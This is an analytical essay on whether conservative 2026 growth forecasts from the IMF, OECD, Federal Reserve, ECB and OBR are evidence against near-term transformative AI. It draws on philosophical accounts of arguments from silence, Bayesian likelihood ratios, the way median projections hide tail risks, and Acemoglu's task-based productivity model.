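# Whether conservative institutional growth forecasts are evidence against near-term transformative AI

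## What the forecasts say and what they are said to count against

An official growth forecast estimates how fast an economy's output will rise over the next few years. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and governments use them to plan budgets. International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of 38 industrialised countries, also publish them. In the forecasts these institutions issued in late 2026, growth continues at an ordinary pace and artificial intelligence (AI) adds a modest amount.

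Some AI researchers and company heads expect much more than this. They think that within a few years AI systems may be able to do most of the thinking work employers now pay people to do, and that the economy could then change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. This view is hard to reconcile with the institutional forecasts, which can therefore be used as evidence against it. The argument is that the IMF and the central banks employ many capable economists, who follow AI closely and have strong reasons to get growth right. If a transformation were a few years away, their forecasts should show some sign of it. They show none, so the transformation is probably not that close. The strength of this argument depends on whether the forecasters would know a transformation was coming, and whether their published forecasts would look any different if they did.

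### The figures in late 2026

The IMF's October outlook projects US economic growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). The OECD's December projections for world growth, reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), are within a tenth of a point of the IMF's. Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026) gives the US Federal Reserve's September projections, which are medians of its policymakers' individual projections, for the first two years, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Mediana das projeções do Fed para PCE e seu núcleo sobem* (2026) gives those for the years after. Bentzien's *EZB-Stabsprojektionen zeigen höhere Inflation 2027 und 2028* (2026) reports the European Central Bank (ECB) staff projections. The *Economic and fiscal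 outlook* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent official forecaster, projects average growth of around 1½% a year, and LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year* (2026) lists the figures for individual years.

| Forecaster and edition | Economy | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | World | 3.1 (2026), 3.4 (2027) |
| IMF, October 2026 | United States | 2.3 (2026), 2.3 (2027) |
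| OECD, December 2026 | World | 3.2 (2026), 3.3 (2027), 3.3 (2028) |
| Federal Reserve, September 2026 | United States | 2.3 (2026), 2.4 (2027), 2.2 (2028), 2.1 (2029), 2.0 (longer run) |
| ECB staff, September 2026 | Euro area | 0.9 (2026), 1.4 (2027), 1.5 (2028) |
| OBR, October 2026 | United Kingdom | 1.2 (2026), 1.0 (2027), 1.6 (2028), 1.8 (2029), 1.7 (2030), 1.6 (2031) |

Each row shows an institution's central projection, the single path it publishes as its main forecast, usually a median or most likely outcome. The OBR describes its own as the mid-point of a wide range.

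These forecasts already include AI, but mostly through the building of its infrastructure. The IMF attributed the small upgrade in its world growth forecast largely to spending on AI infrastructure, which raises demand in the countries that build data centres and in those that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. Part of the boost from US spending goes abroad because the country imports so much of the equipment. Energy affects the forecasts at least as much as AI does. The OBR cut its forecast for British growth in 2027 by about half a percentage point, mainly because of energy prices and interest rates. None of these changes reflects how AI systems will affect output once the data centres are running.

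The institutions have separate estimates of AI's effect on growth. According to Financial Express, the IMF estimates that effective adoption of AI could add up to 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, and the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to productivity growth in its member countries. An OECD working paper, *Miracle or Myth*, gives a somewhat lower range of 0.4 to 0.9 points a year for labour productivity. For total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain, it gives 0.25 to 0.6 points.

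Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said on 7 October that AI could raise global growth by up to half a percentage point, but only if it is "done right", which for her includes access for countries all over the world. The Straits Times, in *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*, also reported that she likened growth of 3.5% instead of 3% for a decade to adding an economy the size of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Compounded over the decade, the extra growth would leave the world economy about 5% larger than it otherwise would have been, which is a large gain but not one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

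The institutions also publish scenarios, which forecasters work out from stated assumptions, with or without a probability. A 2026 OECD report has slow, medium and fast scenarios for AI adoption in seven rich economies. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes them and warns that all such predictions depend heavily on their assumptions. The IMF's October outlook contains a hopeful AI scenario and a gloomy one. In the hopeful one, faster adoption and more investment raise world output by a further 0.6% by 2029. In the gloomy one, which has the larger effect, the productivity gains fail to arrive, investment and asset prices drop, and by 2028 world output is 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower. By comparison, a single year of 30% growth instead of the forecast 3.4% would raise world output by about 26%, more than forty times the gain in the hopeful scenario.

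Officials explain their caution by citing the data so far. Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director at the IMF, told a Reuters forum that the aggregate evidence on productivity is much weaker than the scale of investment might suggest. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, cited a survey in which fewer than 10% of individuals use AI for work daily and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their processes around it.

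The OBR looked for signs of AI in British sector data but was unsure whether it had found any. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026, against 5.6% in the years before the pandemic. In professional, scientific and technical services, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.7%. But it also rose in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1% to 3.2%, and AI is an unlikely cause there. The share of British businesses that report using AI has doubled in two years, to 30%. The OBR kept its March forecast for underlying TFP growth of 0.8% a year by 2030 and said it would keep watching the data.

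### Two senses of "transformative"

People use "transformative AI" in two senses. In the capability sense, it means AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, whatever growth follows. In the growth sense, it means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet the first definition on the day its developer finishes testing it, but meeting the second takes several years, because factories, contracts and new firms have to follow and the growth has to appear in national accounts.

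Explosive growth is a narrower, numerical idea. It means growth at about ten times the recent rate, or around 30% a year for the world economy, which is the figure used in much of the literature. A tenfold increase has a rough precedent. Annual output growth rose from a small fraction of one percent before industrialisation to a few percent afterwards, though the change took more than a century.

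Growth rates like these are easy to misjudge, and converting them to doubling times helps. An economy that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth, % a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The institutions and the believers in explosive growth disagree by much more than a percentage point or two. The 2.5% row is roughly a rich economy's growth with the IMF's half-point added. Growth of 4% would be an extraordinary boom by the standards of the table of forecasts above, but output would still take nearly 18 years to double. At 30%, it would double in less than three. Even adding the top of the OECD's range, 1.2 points, to US growth of 2.3% gives 3.5%, at which output doubles in about 20 years.

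Economists also disagree with one another, so the forecasts don't divide neatly between economists and AI enthusiasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest essay, collects published estimates in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the bottom, with a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has published scenarios in which growth reaches 18% a year. The essay calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Acemoglu's figure comes to about 0.07% a year, so the gap is more than two hundredfold. Korinek's scenario, however, describes what would happen if AI progressed in a certain way, and someone could accept all of its reasoning while thinking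 that kind of progress unlikely.

Short-timeline forecasters, meaning people who give a substantial probability to transformative AI in the capability sense within about five years, mostly make claims about what AI systems will be able to do. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research in the course of 2027. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

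Larger panels have forecast later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so this is also a forecast about capability.

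A growth forecast is direct evidence only about transformative AI in the growth sense. Before a system that can do the work raises measured output, firms have to buy it, trust it and rearrange their operations, and regulators may have to agree. The guest essay in AI Frontiers gives the example of medical imaging. It says AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must still deal with device rules, malpractice liability and insurance codes. According to the essay, electrification took 40 years to spread and computerisation took 20. AI may spread faster, partly because it can do some of the paperwork of its own adoption. Even so, US growth of 2.4% in 2027 is compatible with no such system existing or with a laboratory having finished one that autumn.

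The short range of the yearly forecasts adds to the difficulty. The ECB and OECD figures above stop in 2028, and the Federal Reserve's yearly figures stop in 2029. If transformative AI in the capability sense arrives in 2029 and growth takes three years to respond, a short-timeline forecaster would have been right, and so would every yearly figure in the table. The Federal Reserve's longer-run figure of 2.0% has no end date, so later growth could still prove it wrong.

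The forecasts count against near-term transformative AI in the capability sense only if one assumes that growth would jump soon after AI could do most cognitive work. On that assumption, a forecast of no jump is evidence that such AI will not arrive soon. The inference does not hold for someone who expects a long lag, or who thinks the tasks AI cannot do will hold back everything else. These forecasts should therefore most trouble people who predict both short timelines and quick economic effects.

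### Two readings of the same silence

That the forecasts contain no explosive growth is plain enough. Two accounts of why it is missing lead to quite different conclusions.

On the disbelief reading, informed forecasters have considered explosive growth and think it very unlikely. Much of what the institutions do supports this. The IMF estimates AI's effect and models what happens if adoption speeds up or disappoints, the OECD surveys workers and employers about it, and the OBR has analysed it in a separate paper on productivity. They revise their forecasts because of AI when they see reason to, as the IMF did in October for the countries that make the hardware. They also face consequences for their mistakes. According to the OBR, productivity growth half a point above its forecast could lower British government borrowing by as much as £50 billion, so a forecaster who expected a far larger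 gain would have good reason to include it. These economists know how past technologies spread, and they have heard the AI companies' predictions. On this view, they believe their forecast of 2%, and their belief deserves as much weight as that of any well-informed group with no stake in selling AI.

The blind-spot reading holds that the forecasters' methods or conventions would leave out explosive growth in any case. A central projection is a middle path, which hardly changes when a forecaster adds a one-in-ten chance of something enormous. Forecasters base their productivity assumptions largely on past data and revise them when new data give them reason to. If growth responds to AI only after a lag, those data will be among the last to show a transformation. The alternative scenarios don't cover explosive growth either. The IMF's optimistic scenario assumes that firms adopt AI faster and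 invest more in it, but its result, 0.6% of output by 2029, is far too small to be an attempt to describe machines that do most cognitive work. On this reading, a forecaster following these conventions would have published much the same table in 2026 whether or not a transformation was coming, so the table is not evidence either way. The reading does not imply that a transformation is coming, because the conventions could leave one out even if nobody had any reason to expect it.

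Both readings can be partly true. An institution's economists might have thought hard about explosive growth by 2031 and given it a 3% chance. The median they publish would be almost the same if they had given it 30%, so although their disbelief is real, an outsider could not learn of it from the forecast. How far each reading applies may also differ between institutions, and between forecasts for next year, which can draw on orders, surveys and construction plans, and longer-run forecasts, which rely mostly on past averages.

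## When a forecaster's silence counts as evidence

Both readings fit the same table of forecasts, so the table alone cannot decide between them. What matters is how the table would have looked if a transformation had been on its way. The argument against near-term transformative AI makes an assumption about this, which is easier to see when the argument is laid out in steps:

1. If transformative AI were near, these institutions would probably know.
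2. If they knew, their forecasts would probably show it.
3. Their forecasts do not show it.

So transformative AI is probably not near.

"Near" here means within about five years. "Know" means only that the economists would have come to think a transformation likely, since nobody knows the future.

The claim that the forecasts don't show transformative AI is hard to dispute, since even the IMF's optimistic scenario falls far short of explosive growth. The other two premises are open to doubt. Economists who work mainly on inflation and public debt may not follow AI research closely enough to recognise a transformation in advance. Those who did recognise one might still publish an ordinary central projection because of how institutions construct them.

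The conclusion would be certain if the premises were, and each "probably" in them weakens it. But a weak premise does not turn the forecasts into evidence that transformative AI *is* near. If economists cannot tell whether a transformation is coming, they will publish 2% in either case, and their forecasts should not change a reader's opinion. The forecasts would be evidence that a transformation was near only if institutions were more likely to publish ordinary growth when one was coming than when none was. That could happen if governments silenced economists who correctly predicted a transformation but let those who wrongly predicted one publish, though this scenario is contrived.

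### Would the source have noticed, and would it have said so?

Philosophers call it an argument from silence when a reader infers that something did not happen because a source does not mention it. The term fits growth forecasts, except that they do make a claim about growth itself. If a forecast projects 2.3% growth for 2027, growth of 30% that year would prove it badly wrong. But the projection does not include the probability of explosive growth or a description of what AI systems will be able to do.

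The philosopher Timothy McGrew gives a probabilistic account of arguments from silence in "The Argument from Silence" (2014), which Milstead explains and extends in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). McGrew supposes that an event happened and considers three probabilities: that the author who fails to mention it would have noticed it, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record, if he made one, would have survived and become known to historians. Their product is roughly the probability that we would have a record of the event.

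The standard is more demanding than it sounds. Milstead assumes that the reader starts out undecided, at 50%, and that the author would almost certainly be silent about an event that never happened. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the silence raises the reader's confidence that the event did not happen to 79%. If each is 0.67, her confidence rises to less than 60%, because the three probabilities multiply to only a 30% chance that the event would have left a record.

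Institutions publish their growth forecasts and keep them online, so survival of the record is not a problem here. What matters is McGrew's questions about noticing and recording, which correspond to the premises that the institutions would know that transformative AI was near and that their forecasts would show it.

People often fail to record what they know. Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence* quotes the nineteenth-century writer Isaac Taylor on "the most extraordinary silence of historians" about facts they must have known. Inscriptions, coins and buildings establish some important facts that no ancient writer mentions. A source may also have reasons to keep quiet. Madsen and Yousefi, behavioural scientists at the London School of Economics, built a probabilistic model of when people can draw conclusions from missing evidence, and suggest that a source's silence often reflects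 a conflict in its motives. A central bank economist who privately expected explosive growth might keep publishing a forecast of 2% growth for fear of alarming the markets or looking foolish.

Milstead's own case has a further complication that growth forecasts share. In the 1870s Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John as we have them, because Eusebius, a later church historian, never mentions that he did. J. B. Lightfoot replied that this argument depends on two people's silence, since Papias would have had to mention the Gospels and Eusebius would then have had to report it. Milstead therefore asks McGrew's questions about each man separately, which makes six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, the silence raises an undecided reader's confidence that Papias did not know these Gospels to about 79%. If each is 0.6, her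 confidence rises only to about 51%.

Economists at the IMF are in much the same position as Eusebius, because they learn about progress in AI largely from the people who build and test the systems. So the premise that the institutions would know involves several steps. A developer has to see that its systems will soon be able to do most cognitive work, the evidence has to get out, and economists have to hear of it and believe it. But McGrew notes that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only a lower limit on the probability that evidence turns up. The product leaves out other routes, such as an economist trying an AI system at her own desk or noticing that firms have stopped hiring.

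### Goldberg's conditions

Most people draw conclusions from silence every day without any harm. Someone who has heard nothing about an earthquake in her city this morning can safely believe that there wasn't one. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, took the thought behind such beliefs as the title of a chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In his book *Relying on Others* (2010) he gave five conditions that make a belief of this kind reliable enough for knowledge. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets them out:

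- Source existence: some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
- Reliable coverage: that source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
- Sufficient interval: the source has had enough time to find the thing out and report it.
- Silence: the person has come across no such report.
- Receptivity: if the source had reported it, the person would have come across the report.

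Bayruns García tests the conditions on two invented cases. In one, Victoria overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have seen it in the newspapers. All five conditions hold. Large newspapers cover wars, they do so reliably, they would have the story online within an hour or so, Victoria has seen nothing, and her internet connection works. The newspapers' silence is therefore evidence against the rumour, and she is right to dismiss it.

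The other case is set in Detroit in the mid-1980s. Jim, a white industrial worker, overhears a colleague say that the police regularly stop Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim doesn't believe it either, because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. The claim is true, and although the newspaper exists and Jim has seen no report in it, the condition of reliable coverage isn't met. Bayruns García's explanation is that prejudice makes news organisations less likely to report on racial injustice, and that the structure of an unjust society makes the reports that do appear less likely to reach people like Jim.

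Jim and Victoria reason in the same way, and Jim could not learn from the silence alone that his case is the bad one. He would have to know something about how newspapers choose their stories. Goldberg therefore holds that a person is justified in such a belief only if she is sensitive to the institutions and practices that make the coverage reliable. She need not be right every time. Victoria's belief would still have been justified if a fault had kept the newspapers from reporting on wars during the hour in which she was wondering, because her sources are good enough in general. Similarly, anyone who cites the IMF's silence as evidence needs some idea of how the IMF arrives at its growth forecasts.

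The forecasts easily meet the silence and receptivity conditions on Goldberg's list. No central projection in the table includes explosive growth, and if the IMF had forecast 30% growth for next year, everyone interested in the subject would have heard.

Whether these institutions are a source we would expect to report on transformative AI depends on which sense of "transformative" is meant. Their job is to report on output, prices and public finances, so they are an obvious source on transformative AI in the growth sense. They have no comparable duty to report on what AI systems can do, so their silence is only indirect evidence about transformative AI in the capability sense.

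Reliable coverage is harder to judge. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) say a source has good coverage if, for a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on it has evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. A source can meet this standard on one subject and fail it on another, as the *Free Press* might with baseball and policing. Central banks may come close to meeting it for next quarter's inflation. It is hard to say from experience whether they would for a second Industrial Revolution, because nobody published official growth forecasts during the first.

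A smaller doubt is that the institutions revise their forecasts only a few times a year, so a forecast issued in October may leave out a development from September. But economists have had plenty of time to consider the AI companies' predictions and the evidence that has built up over several years.

Goldberg's conditions and McGrew's questions share a requirement, which Wallach (2019) states in *Inference from absence*. The absence of evidence is telling only where one would strongly expect to find that evidence. Archaeology, Wallach's subject, often meets this requirement because people who settle in a place leave a great deal of material behind. In the early 1930s an archaeologist excavated Et-Tell, the mound scholars generally identified as the biblical city of Ai, and found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many of her contemporaries concluded that the events the Book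 of Joshua places there had not happened. She had found a few sherds that might belong to the Middle Bronze Age, but archaeologists later dismissed them as out of context, much as one might dismiss the small gain in the IMF's hopeful scenario.

Missing fossils are weaker evidence by comparison, because so few animals leave any. Coelacanths, a group of ancient fish, disappear from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought they were extinct until living ones turned up in the twentieth century. People who disagree about the growth forecasts are in effect disagreeing about whether the forecasts would show faster growth if transformative AI were near.

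### How far the forecasts should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If T stands for "transformative AI is near" and F for "the institutions publish a conservative forecast", the rule is:

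P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)]

The left-hand side is the odds of near-term transformative AI after seeing the forecast, and the first bracket on the right is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a conservative forecast if transformative AI is near divided by the probability of the same forecast if transformative AI is not near. A ratio of 1 means the forecast is not evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the forecast counts against near-term transformative AI.

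Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers that follow are illustrations. Historians face the same problem. John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, thought in 1966 that it might be impossible to determine the probabilities for a particular historian and event, and that historians would have to keep relying on "their hunches". Milstead proposes using a range, from the weakest values one can reasonably defend to the strongest.

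Suppose a reader gives near-term transformative AI a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, before she considers the forecasts. She leans towards the blind-spot reading, so she thinks a conservative forecast is 90% likely if transformative AI is near and 98% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.92 gives odds of about 0.23, or a probability of 18.7%, so the forecasts lower her estimate by just over one percentage point.

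Another reader also starts at 20% but leans towards the disbelief reading. He expects that informed economists would usually see a transformation coming and say so, and puts the chance of a conservative forecast at 40% if transformative AI is near and 95% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.42, which lowers his odds from 0.25 to about 0.105 and his probability from 20% to 9.5%.

The table also shows what each reader should conclude if the institutions had forecast explosive growth instead. For simplicity, it includes only two kinds of forecast, conservative and explosive.

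| Illustration (both start at 20%) | Conservative forecast if near | Conservative forecast if not near | Probability after a conservative forecast | Probability after an explosive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards blind spot | 90% | 98% | 18.7% | 56% |
| Leans towards disbelief | 40% | 95% | 9.5% | 75% |

The two readers differ mainly over how likely the institutions would be to give a sign if a transformation were near. She puts the chance at 10% and he puts it at 60%. As in McGrew's account, this chance is roughly the probability that the economists would know multiplied by the probability that, if they knew, their forecasts would show it. His 60% could come from 75% for knowing and 80% for showing. Her 10% could come from 50% and 20%, or from 90% and 11%. So she could be 90% confident that the economists would see a transformation coming and still learn almost nothing from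 their forecasts, because that knowledge would rarely reach the published figures.

Her update is small but not zero. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, explains that if a cause makes an observation more likely, then failing to make that observation is evidence against the cause. The evidence is stronger the more likely the cause was to produce the observation. If she thinks the institutions are even slightly more likely to forecast explosive growth when it is coming than when it isn't, their failure to forecast it must lower her probability a little.

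An explosive forecast would have moved her much further, from 20% to 56%. Her current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Because she gives a conservative forecast a 96.4% chance, the small drop it causes has to be balanced by a much larger rise if the forecast is explosive.

An explosive forecast might well deserve more weight than the table gives it. She allowed a 2% chance that the institutions would forecast explosive growth by mistake, but because they are cautious, 0.1% may be more accurate. With that change, a conservative forecast would put her probability at 18.4% instead of 18.7%, but an explosive forecast would put it at about 96%. If the IMF projected world growth of 30%, even people who now ignore its projections should take notice.

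These calculations apply only to someone whose 20% estimate does not already account for the forecasts. Most people who follow the subject have known for years that the IMF does not predict explosive growth, and may have lowered their estimates because of it. If they did, applying the likelihood ratio to their current estimate would count the same evidence twice.

Conservative forecasts from several institutions also shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because the institutions are far from independent. They use much the same national accounts and similar methods, and they read one another's reports. If a shared convention keeps explosive growth out of one central projection, it will keep it out of all five, and the fifth conservative forecast then adds almost nothing to the first. If the five institutions had instead reached their forecasts independently, the first reader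 could multiply her odds by 0.92 five times, lowering her probability to 14%, and the second reader's probability would fall to about 0.3%.

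## What a central projection leaves out

The two readers in the last section disagreed about how likely the institutions would be to give some sign if a transformation were near. That likelihood depends partly on how an institution turns its economists' beliefs into a single published figure.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 14% chance that the economy will grow by 20% next year and an 86% chance that it will grow by 2%. Her median forecast is 2%. Her mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 20, or about 4.5%. If her institution publishes the median, readers see the same 2% they would get from a colleague who thinks 20% growth is impossible.

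| Chance of 20% growth (otherwise 2%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 14% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 2% | 7.4% |
| 49% | 2% | 10.8% |

The median stays at 2% until the chance of 20% growth passes one half, and then it jumps to 20%.

Forecasters are uncertain about growth even in an ordinary year, so some chance of much faster growth raises their median slightly. If ordinary growth follows a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation of one point, a 14% chance of 20% growth lifts the median to about 2.2%, and a 30% chance lifts it to about 2.6%. But a forecaster who saw no chance of 20% growth and was just optimistic about consumer spending could publish the same medians.

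A "most likely outcome" can be even less informative than a median. Someone who gives 2% growth a 40% chance, and growth of 10%, 20% and 30% a 20% chance each, thinks rapid growth is more likely than not. Her most likely outcome is still 2%, although her median is 10% and her mean is 12.8%. The Federal Reserve's figures are further limited because they are medians across policymakers, and would hardly change if a few policymakers wrote down 20%.

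Forecasters have good reasons to publish a middle figure. A finance ministry that planned for the forecaster's mean of 4.5% would be planning for a growth rate she thinks will not happen, and in 86 cases out of 100 it would collect much less tax than it expected. But a median of 2% shows outsiders only that the forecaster puts the chance of explosive growth that year below one half.

Many short-timeline forecasters would also project growth of about 2%. Someone who gives transformative AI in the capability sense a 20% chance within five years would still publish that median if the IMF hired her to write its outlook. A 2% median conflicts with the view that explosive growth will probably come within the forecast period. If the IMF's economists came to hold that view, an honest median would have to reflect it. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that their projection would reveal what they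 knew if they thought a transformation was likely and imminent, but much less safe if they thought it was merely possible.

### Horizons, current policy and the fear of alarm

"Imminent" is a strict condition, because a forecaster can think a transformation will probably come within seven years and still give ordinary median growth for every year in the first section's table. Suppose she thinks that explosive growth, if it has not already begun, has a 10% chance of beginning in each year from 2027. The chance that it will have begun is then 19% by 2028 and 41% by 2031, and first exceeds 50% in 2033. Her median would therefore show ordinary growth in every year through 2032, and the OBR's yearly figures, which run further than any others in the table, stop in 2031.

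Budget forecasters also work from current policy. The OBR has to assume the British government's stated policies, and the Congressional Budget Office, its US counterpart, assumes that current law stays in place. If AI began to replace office workers in large numbers, governments would probably change taxes, benefits and the rules on AI, and a current-policy projection would leave those changes out. But this convention explains little of the missing growth, because progress in AI is not a policy and forecasters are free to raise their productivity assumptions to account for it. The convention may even make the forecasts too high, since forecasters who expected governments to restrict AI severely would have to leave those restrictions out.

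Institutions may also hold back for fear of causing alarm. In July 2026 the IMF warned of a "possible correction in technology-driven expectations" and avoided the word "bubble". Monica de Bolle, a former IMF economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Straight Arrow News that international institutions take care to avoid language that could cause needless alarm or become self-fulfilling. "The fund will not talk about some economic vulnerabilities outright," she said, and she thought the Federal Reserve did the same for the same reason.

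This account of how the IMF chooses its words comes from one former insider, who was talking about a crash. A warning of a crash can help cause one, because investors who believe it will sell. A forecast of explosive growth might unsettle bond markets or frighten workers, but it is less clear that the IMF would feel the same need to keep quiet about it. De Bolle also thought the risk of a correction was already lowering the IMF's projections, which would mean its caution affected the wording more than the numbers. By October the IMF had published its gloomy scenario, in which investment and asset prices fall. De Bolle's remarks make it somewhat more believable that an institution would play down a transformation it expected, but they are not evidence that any institution has done so.

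The same July outlook suggests that the IMF can be slow to detect AI's effects on the economy. Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy director of its research department, told reporters that the strength of AI investment had been a surprise. South Korea's economy grew at a rate of 7.5% in the first quarter, mostly because of exports of semiconductors and other AI hardware. That was about four times what the IMF had projected in April, when the quarter was already over. If economists can be this far behind on exports that have already been recorded, they cannot rely on recent data to warn them of what AI will do to productivity in five years, and they need a model instead.

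### Acemoglu's calculation

Several institutions have borrowed their task-based model from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu divides the economy's work into tasks, estimates which of them AI will affect and how much cheaper it will make them, and adds up the savings.

The adding up relies on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a small fall in the cost of one activity raises productivity in the whole economy by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, total factor productivity rises by 0.2%. Workers will also move between jobs and prices will shift, but in an efficient, competitive economy these effects are negligible as long as the original change is small.

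Acemoglu's method requires four numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper that applies the method to 31 countries, sets out the first three. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) takes the fourth from Acemoglu.

1. AI can affect 19.9% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
2. For 23% of those tasks, the benefits of using AI exceed the costs.
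3. In those tasks, AI reduces labour costs by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the tasks, and capital for the rest.

The calculation is then:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The first two numbers mean that AI changes about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and the last two mean that it makes those tasks about 15% cheaper. Together, these effects raise total factor productivity by about 0.7%, which Acemoglu spreads over ten years. He considers even this too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn, while harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend more on context. When he allows for the harder tasks, the gain falls below 0.53%.

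The formula has a ceiling because each of its inputs is a fraction. If AI could do every task in the economy, was always worth using, and eliminated labour costs entirely, the first three inputs would all be 1. The formula would then give a gain of 57%, which would add about 4.6% a year to growth over ten years. Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, though. If costs actually fell by 57%, the same resources would produce 2.3 times as much, which is growth of 8.8% a year for a decade. By comparison, growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost 14 times as large over the same period.

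The gain also happens only once. When firms have automated every task worth automating, growth returns to its old rate. Assuming that the whole gain arrives within a year would give a short burst of very fast growth, but no setting of the formula produces a decade of it. A model can produce that only with feedback, in which extra output funds more AI, which then produces still more output or speeds up research. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* has no such feedback, but other growth models do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites one in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottleneck tasks, if automation advances fast enough.

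Misch and colleagues acknowledge that their model is unsuitable for estimating large transformational effects, such as new industries or faster scientific discovery. An economist who uses it will therefore get a modest or moderate estimate whether or not a transformation is coming. If the institutions' economists rely on such estimates, the premise that the institutions would know about a coming transformation is doubtful.

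### How far the inputs move the result

The formula can give very different results below its ceiling. Economists who changed only one or two inputs have produced estimates several times as large as Acemoglu's.

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, made the estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses economic policy. He keeps the formula and the 23% but puts the exposed share at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both shares come from the same data, in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues sorted work tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. They also gave each group a score for convenience, with 0.5 for the group of tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90%. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu took that score to mean AI could do exactly half of each task, and he excluded the group because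 he was counting only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70%.

He estimates that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Its yearly contribution to growth rises and then falls, as one would expect from a one-time gain. It is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 points in the early 2030s, and halves by the end of that decade. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points remains, because the industries that AI affects most also tend to have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy.

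Misch and colleagues ran 44 scenarios with different combinations of inputs. Europe gains about 0.8% with Acemoglu's numbers and 1.1% in their preferred scenario, which uses a more generous measure of exposure. They repeated the 1.1% figure in an IMF blog post, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025). Across all the scenarios, Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1%. They also estimate that if occupational licensing, the EU's AI Act and privacy laws halved AI's reach in the work they cover, these rules could together reduce the European gain by more than 30%.

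Their 1.1% is a gain over five years, whereas Acemoglu's 0.7% is over ten. The formula doesn't specify a time period, so each economist has to decide how quickly the gain will arrive. If Acemoglu had chosen five years for the same 0.7%, his estimate of AI's effect on annual growth would have doubled without any change in what he thought AI could do.

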